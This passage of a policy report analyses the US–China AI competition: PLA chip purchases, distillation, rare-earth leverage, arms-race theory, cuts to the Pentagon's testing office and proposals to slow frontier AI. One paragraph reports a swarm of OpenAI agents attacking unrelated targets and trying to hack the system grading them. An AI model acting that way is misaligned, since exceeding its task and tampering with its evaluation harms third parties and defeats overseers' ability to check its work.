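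In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

The PLA also benefits indirectly when Chinese companies train models on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack" and add "intelligent penetration" to a training system for cyber operations. They conclude that slowing China's leading AI companies would also slow the PLA.

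These documents are good evidence of demand, but they do not show whether the chips arrived or how many the PLA has, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of its use. Many requests also specify Chinese technology. The documents cannot show how much better the PLA's systems would be without the controls, which matters most for judging the controls.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. Controls led to failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but suppliers adapted by setting up shell companies or putting American chips in Chinese-brand servers. Some units rented computing time inside China, so customs officers had no shipment to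 the military to stop.

Nvidia, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, responded that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the PLA requested. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 linked computers, worth about $55 million. If each computer held eight AI chips, a common number, the cluster would have about 3,800, too few to compete with the leading laboratories but plenty for adapting and running models that civilian companies have already trained.

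### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer can reuse each expensive answer many times, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. But the smaller model does not acquire all the abilities of the stronger one, and training it still takes computing power.

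In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "malicious" distillation. They accept that the technique has legitimate uses, but say these companies took billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around the developers' bans on Chinese users. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

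In the advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error does not disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the specifics.

Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

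The more important dispute for export policy is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, tighter chip controls alone will not restore a large American lead.

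Military researchers use distillation too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some collected by the Jamestown Foundation. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had GPT-3.5 summarise military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so even an old American model was useful to them.

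Two other military teams used distillation to shrink models that interpret images, one for drones that have lost contact with their operators and one for tactical equipment in simulated operations at sea. These projects may not have involved an American model, because engineers also use distillation to compress their own models. Published papers do not show that any of this technology is in service.

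### Rare earths and drone parts

China has its own leverage through rare earths, which manufacturers use to make strong, heat-resistant magnets for drone motors and the fins that steer missiles. A single F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kilograms of rare-earth materials. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the magnets.

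China has used its control of rare earths to loosen American controls on chips. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe ran short of magnets. That July the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on magnets.

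The two governments repeated the exchange that autumn. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies already on it. Ten days later Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls and said it would generally refuse exports for foreign military use. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

American law already restricts Chinese magnets in weapons, but the Pentagon does not always know what its suppliers use. In 2022 it paused deliveries of the F-35 after finding a Chinese alloy in an engine magnet. In July 2025 it invested $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. Weapons need only small amounts of rare earths, so a stockpile could cover a short interruption, but replacing China's refineries and magnet factories will take years.

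Drone makers depend on China for motors, batteries and cameras. After China imposed sanctions on the American manufacturer Skydio in October 2024, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Ukraine relies on many of the same parts, and both the Ukrainian and Russian armies would struggle to replace them quickly. China can therefore disrupt the supply of the cheap, numerous weapons that matter most in Ukraine, while American chip controls have little effect on them.

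### Do the controls buy time?

Chip output is the best evidence that the controls hold back a rival's military. In December 2025 an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations projected that the AI chips made by Huawei, China's leading supplier, would provide about 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his own government's policy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had less reason to exaggerate when he said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

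As the Arena scores showed, the gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The gap between models could have been wider if all the controls had worked as intended. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling has probably undermined the controls significantly, and CSET researchers made a similar judgement in September 2026. The narrow gap is therefore good evidence that the controls, as enforced, have not given the United States a commanding lead, but it shows little about what well-enforced controls could achieve.

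Critics argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry by giving it guaranteed customers. Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips. But China was trying to replace foreign technology well before 2022, as its Made in China 2025 programme shows.

Beijing has also discouraged purchases that Washington permits. In 2025 it warned companies against buying the H20, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The first chips under Chinese import licences arrived in August, when domestic chips already dominated the market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

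Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter but has now stopped shipping them and left China out of its data-centre forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips.

Chinese companies still seem to want the H200. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that an estimated 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that a price quoted on the mainland for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year. The estimate may be too high, since if all of those chips came from that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, they would have sold for only $4,000 each. Still, the high prices suggest that orders are weak more because of Beijing's import policy than because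 of a lack of demand.

If so, relaxing American controls would not end China's drive for self-reliance. It would let Beijing import chips where it is short of them and protect its own industry elsewhere. The controls may have strengthened that drive but did not start it, and nobody can measure how much they have sped up Chinese chipmakers' progress.

The evidence is stronger that controls harden the rivalry, because the exchanges of 2025 followed one another within days or weeks. Each government is now paying to reduce its dependence on the other. How much any delay helps the United States militarily also depends on how it uses the time. A few more months' lead in frontier models will not help much with cheap drones, where the Pentagon's main problems have been procurement and manufacturing. It could matter more in cyber operations, because an agency can start using a better model almost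 at once.

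## Is it an arms race, and does calling it one weaken safeguards?

The United States and China are not in an AI arms race by the usual academic definition, although they watch and copy each other and many of their officials believe they are racing. That belief can weaken safeguards. The Pentagon has halved the staff of its independent weapons-testing office, citing the need for speed, and American politicians have used competition with China as an argument against regulating AI. But for the companies that build frontier models, commercial competition probably puts more pressure on safety than rivalry between states does.

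### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed defining an arms race as two or more states increasing their military spending unusually fast at the same time because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered spending growth of 4–5% a year after inflation normal, and growth above 10%, which can reach 20–25%, a sign of an arms race.

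In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst in Washington, applied this definition to military AI. He accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable and interdependent, but found that spending on military AI was far too small to meet it. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

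His conclusion still mostly holds.

| Wallace's test | Military AI in 2021, according to Scharre | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable capabilities and interdependent policies | Arguably met | Met; their best AI models are now close |
| Unusually fast growth in spending on both sides | Not met | Not met, though US spending may soon jump |
| Rivalry causes the growth | Not examined in detail | Partly met |

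China's official defence budget rose by about 7% in both 2025 and 2026, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. President Trump's request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027 is about 50% more than the 2026 total, so American spending would pass the threshold if Congress approved the request. But Wallace's definition requires at least two countries, and the request covers all defence spending. Russian military spending grew by an estimated 38% in 2024, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

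Spending on military AI alone is harder to measure. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. That is more than two and a half times Bloomberg's figure for 2020, though the two figures cover different things. The request is only about 1.3% of American defence spending, and private investors put over 20 times as much into AI in the United States in 2025.

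Rivalry explains some US and Chinese activity, such as Replicator and the PLA's requests for AI to find submarines, but commercial and economic motives matter too.

Budgets are a poor guide to software that is cheap to copy, but other measures have problems too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story by picking the right ones.

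Scharre prefers to call the contest a security dilemma, a term that does not require rapid growth in spending. He also describes a looser sense of "arms race" from biology, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other without either gaining a lasting advantage. The competition between drones and jammers in Ukraine fits that sense well.

### Is it better to be first or to adopt widely?

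New military technology has seldom worked like a race, in which the first to cross the finish line wins. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them to much greater effect in 1940 by combining them with radios, aircraft and motorised infantry.

Michael Horowitz made a similar point about AI in a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review, arguing that the length of a leader's advantage depends partly on where the technology comes from. If a military application grows out of commercial AI, rivals can buy or copy it, so the lead will be short. If only armed forces have a use for it, the lead may last longer. An army also has to change its training, organisation and tactics before it benefits much from a new technology. The Army units in Steckler's study that left their drones at home show how an armed force can own a technology without adopting it.

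Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* extends the argument to whole economies. It compares two explanations of how technology makes countries powerful. In the first, a country gains by dominating a new industry while profits are high. In the second, which Ding prefers, it gains by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries over several decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass production more widely. The United States also trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, but it did not overtake the United States, where more industries used computers.

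If Ding is right, the number of people who can apply AI in factories, hospitals and army units will matter more than a few months' lead in frontier models. But his cases are about economic power over decades, so they may not apply to a war over Taiwan, which might last weeks.

People who want the United States to move fast reply that AI may not follow the old pattern, because it can help build its own successor. A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is faster. For example, if AI models' ability to find software flaws doubled every year, a country six months ahead would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival at finding them. If that ability doubled every two months, the same lead would make the country eight times as capable.

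AI progress seems to be speeding up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This strengthens the argument for being first in cyber operations much more than the argument for being first in drones.

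In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these other factors irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it. This is a problem for anyone who replies that faster progress in AI makes a lead more valuable, because it also makes skipping precautions more dangerous.

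### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams, which could be companies or countries, trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

The model has four quantities:

- **Number of teams (n).**
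- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. If the winner's level is 0.7, its AI works with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.
- **Importance of capability (µ).** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
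- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with a probability of 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives the equilibrium:

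s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 are both completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected value rises to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach a level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value is then only 0.25, half of what it was when both were completely safe.

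The table shows the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and levels of enmity, using the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More teams make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own skill and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity makes a disaster less likely in every case, most of all when nobody knows anyone's skill.

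Surprisingly, information about the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team's precautions depend on its lead over the second. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2. This gives some support to using export controls to widen the American lead, because a country far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. It also suggests that the present contest, with American and Chinese models nearly level, is the kind in which rivals take the fewest precautions.

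Secrecy has drawbacks, so it would be a mistake for governments simply to hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust and so make agreements harder. Jervis's work suggests that a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may also assume the worst. In this model, that would mean believing that enmity is higher or the race closer than it really is.

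The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, which Horowitz and Ding doubt. That assumption fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits the purchase of targeting software, where both sides can have the product and a failure may mostly hurt the army that uses it. In the model, being careful always slows a team down, but in practice testing sometimes saves time by revealing a fault before a factory has built thousands of copies.

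### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether American weapons work under realistic combat conditions. It is separate from the programmes that buy the weapons, so its staff have less reason to hide bad results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate every function that the law does not require and cut its staff by about half. A defence official gave DefenseScoop the earlier staffing numbers.

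| Staff | Before May 2025 | After Hegseth's order |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 82 | 30 |
| Military | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 94 | 45 |

Military Times (2025) counts one senior leader separately, which brings the new total to 46. A letter from Senator Warren (2026) also cites a report that the office's budget would fall by 80%.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed the change a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the testing office had lost many of the officers who assessed individual weapons, which reduced its capacity to oversee tests for 173 weapon programmes. As the testing office's staff fell from 94 to 45, the number of programmes per person rose from fewer than two to nearly four, and some of the 45 do administrative work.

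Weaker oversight already appears to be affecting troops. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the auditors found weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. In August 2026 the Pentagon also ended the office's public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts save money, while critics expect them to lead to expensive mistakes.

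It is less clear that talk of an arms race caused the cuts. In his order, Hegseth said that the office's redundant functions were affecting the department's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the change could speed up deliveries, but at the expense of independent oversight. However, the administration was cutting staff across the federal government at the time, and the office tests ships and aircraft as well as AI. Hegseth's memorandum on an "AI arms race" came more than seven months after the order. The cuts therefore strongly suggest that the Pentagon gave up safeguards for speed, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry with China was the reason.

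Schedule pressure can be dangerous even without a foreign race. Scharre gives the older example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

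### Race talk as an argument against regulation

The link between the race and weaker safeguards is more explicit in civilian AI policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to beat its rivals. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters said that state laws could make the United States lose the race.

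Abiri takes it as given that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would make the country safer. He says this depends on three assumptions.

The first claim is that a lead will last. Abiri answers that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads are short, but people who favour speed can also cite it. If a rival can close a gap in a year, it can also get ahead in a year, so a country that slows down alone may soon be second.

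The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri relies heavily on environmental law, where studies have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and argues that emission standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is useful but limited, because car makers had years to adapt to a new standard, while AI companies now release new models every few months.

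The third assumption is that moving faster improves security overall. Abiri expects the opposite, because the same unregulated models would be available to foreign propagandists, groups that want biological weapons and eventually anyone racing to deploy AI that nobody can control. This is his most important argument and the hardest to test. It depends on how well regulation would prevent such misuse, and a rule in one country does little to control a model that anyone can download from another.

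Appeals to the race have not always prevented regulation. The US Senate voted 99 to one in July 2025 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. China itself has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment since 2023. Abiri shows convincingly that companies and politicians use the race to argue against rules. It is much harder to know which rules they would have accepted without that argument, since companies also oppose regulation in industries where China is no threat.

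### Other pressures on safety

Scharre warned in a 2019 article, summarised by CNAS (2019), that the real danger was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception could lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI. There are several reasons to doubt that it will always have this effect.

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, as Carnegie's study of American bottlenecks shows. Scharre explains that this slowness does not protect against haste, because an organisation can be slow at one stage and careless at another. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began production before the aircraft's first test flight. A later head of Pentagon purchasing called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

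Commanders have their own reason to want reliable weapons, since their troops may die if the weapons fail. The American captain who postponed an AI update off Yemen did so without any order from a regulator. In China, Xi has asked for rigorous tests under combat conditions, and the state company CETC has complained about hype. But armed forces also accept accidents as part of their work. Accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly a third of all who died in that period. An officer who wants a reliable weapon may still accept an imperfect one if the alternative is none.

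For the companies that make frontier models, the nearest competitor is usually another American company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees with him on this point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he describes a few companies competing for market share and investors' money, and considers this a recipe for the worst outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for the same customers even if the United States and China settled their differences.

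Commercial and geopolitical competition can reinforce each other. A company rushing for commercial reasons can tell Congress that any delay would help China, and the Pentagon can then base its own deadlines on the company's release dates.

### The case for moving fast

The argument for speed begins with deterrence. A state is less likely to attack if it expects to lose, and it judges its chances by the forces its opponent has ready. Weapons still in testing when a crisis begins may come too late, especially if the war is short. Some build-ups are therefore worth making by Glaser's test, even if the rival responds.

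If China promised to slow down, Washington would also have no dependable way to check what Chinese data centres were training. Restraint in a Stag Hunt depends on trust, and a government responsible for its citizens' safety may reasonably decide that it lacks that trust.

If the United States hurries unnecessarily, it wastes money and fields some faulty equipment, most of which it can repair or withdraw, whereas it could lose a war if it waits and China gains a large advantage. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with hurrying and says that Trump is right about the importance of winning. Bauschard, a critic of the race, accepts part of this argument, writing that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues.

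This is a strong case for having good forces ready, but it doesn't justify every shortcut. The comparison of risks assumes that the worst result of haste is faulty equipment. Haste could also lead to an AI system that its makers cannot control, or a mistaken attack during a crisis, and that damage may be impossible to repair. Deterrence also depends on weapons that work. In the American drone programmes, most of the delay has come from contracts, factories and scattered authority, so fixing those could save more time than removing about 50 people from a testing office.

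### Proposals to slow down on purpose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that nobody slows down alone because "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, in case that is needed.

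Dario Amodei went further in September, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

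Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first step.

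On 30 November Amodei added an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block the training or release of a model, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would also keep American export controls on China.

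OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to protect themselves from smaller ones. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, while companies that make small custom models cannot. In September he had also dismissed the alarm over AI as a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). His point about costs is serious, but a law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most capable models. Such a law would not cover the small models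 that anyone can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates.

Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the company currently winning proposes it. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, since it would make the rules binding on everyone and let the government enforce them, but it has not yet led to any binding rules. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

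The objection about China is the hardest to answer. An American law would slow only the companies it covers, so without Chinese cooperation the United States could slow down only while its lead lasted. Amodei hopes to lengthen that lead with export controls while negotiating with Beijing. These aims conflict, because the controls have already led China to retaliate and may make cooperation less likely.

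Anthropic's conduct shows how strong the pressure is. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But it chose to wait only 14 days before using a new model to build its successor, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to investors and competition. If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of each cycle, and a 14-day wait about a thirteenth. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep using the older model during the wait.

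All these proposals are aimed at the companies that develop frontier models. They would not restore the Pentagon's testing staff, and a model that passed every audit could still be unreliable at a task its developers never tested, such as choosing targets under jamming.

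## Does the competition make war between the powers more likely?

The competition probably makes war between the powers somewhat more likely, but nobody has measured by how much. In the past, disputes that followed an arms race turned into wars more often than other disputes, although researchers disagree about why. AI adds several dangers, such as less time to decide in a crisis. Most are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them so far.

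### Arms races and war since 1816

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each power's military spending was growing before a dispute, then multiplied the two rates. He counted a high result as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers soon found problems with this result. Growth rates of 25% and 4% give the same score as two rates of 10%, so a build-up by one side could look like a race. Wallace also split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his cases of war. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl, 1983) corrected for such problems and found no clear link between arms races and war. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars did not follow an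 arms race.

The 77% figure offers limited reassurance because most disputes had no arms race before them, so most wars could begin without one even if arms races made war more likely. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested several measures of arms races, including Diehl's, on several sets of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and escalation every time. Leaving out the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference.

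| | Became a war | Did not | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes after an arms race | 14 | 39 | 26% |
| Other disputes | 17 | 187 | 8% |

If arms races and war were unrelated, we would expect about 6 of the disputes in the top row to have become wars, and a gap as large as the actual one would appear by chance about three times in 10,000. Yet nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

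This link does not prove that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race could frighten a state into striking first, or strengthen politicians who favour force. But a quarrel over territory could cause both the arms race and the war, and states sometimes arm because they already expect to fight. The studies also cover only disputes that happened, so they miss any case in which strong forces discouraged a rival from starting one.

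A 2011 study by Rider, Findley and Diehl, cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, found that arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals. The United States and China are rivals, but their competition in AI doesn't meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, and his data came from military budgets that mostly paid for ships, guns and troops. The historical record is therefore a reason for concern, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether this competition will lead to war.

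### Less time to decide

AI speeds up finding targets and planning strikes, so a government that fears a sudden attack may have less time to check a warning and may hand part of the decision to software. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Automation could appeal most to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but software can still influence the warnings and options those people see.

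Cold War records show why time matters. From 1977 to 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. Haste also weakened safeguards during the Cuban missile crisis, when crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana put nuclear missiles on alert so quickly that a single crew could physically have launched them without permission.

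The evidence that AI has shortened decisions comes from conventional air strikes, and a leader deciding whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons would face a very different choice. The Institute for Economics and Peace says on its Vision of Humanity website that AI has cut the time spent reviewing a strike from about a day to about 20 seconds in several conflicts. But its only example of such a short review is Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, where analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each suggested target.

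AI could also give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so if software ruled out a false alarm in one minute instead of five, leaders would have four more minutes to think. AI could also calm a crisis by providing better information, for example by showing that a rival's troops had stayed in their barracks. Rendall and colleagues add that AI may be less prone to the emotions that distort human judgement, though it can inherit biases from its training data and opponents can deceive it. The effect depends largely on whether governments use the time AI saves to check a warning or to act sooner.

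### Accidents between autonomous systems

An autonomous weapon could mistake another power's ship or aircraft for a target. The risk is greatest where rival forces operate close together. Chinese ships regularly confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. If an autonomous Chinese boat sank a Philippine one, the United States might have to respond before it knew whether a Chinese commander had ordered the attack.

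No such clash between the three powers has become public. Some accidents with machines may also be less dangerous than accidents with crews, because losing a drone kills no crew members and so creates less pressure to retaliate. President Trump, for example, called off air strikes after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. Such restraint would be much harder if a drone had killed sailors.

### Cyber access that looks like an attack

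If a government found an intruder in its power grid during a crisis, it could mistake spying for the first move of a war. An undetected intrusion can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Both sides might then expect to win, the compromised state because it trusted weapons that would fail and the intruder because it relied on access it might soon lose.

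Governments have so far reacted calmly to finding foreign hackers in their networks, but the United States had months to investigate the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon and was not in a military crisis. During a confrontation over Taiwan, officials might have only hours. AI tools could help them find intruders earlier, but the tools have also made attacks cheaper for criminals. This makes an unrelated break-in during a crisis more likely.

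### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. If AI could locate them, for example by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals, an enemy might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down any missiles fired from the rest. The threatened state would then have a reason to use its weapons before it lost them.

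An attacker would need to be almost perfect, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If it had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking all ten would be only 35%. Even a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers would give it only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The other side would also develop countermeasures, and AI might help it hide its weapons.

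Even so, an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. There is good evidence of this fear. Russian military writers worry that AI will expose their nuclear forces, and the PLA has asked Chinese companies for software that recognises submarines from sonar data.

### War to stop a rival from getting ahead

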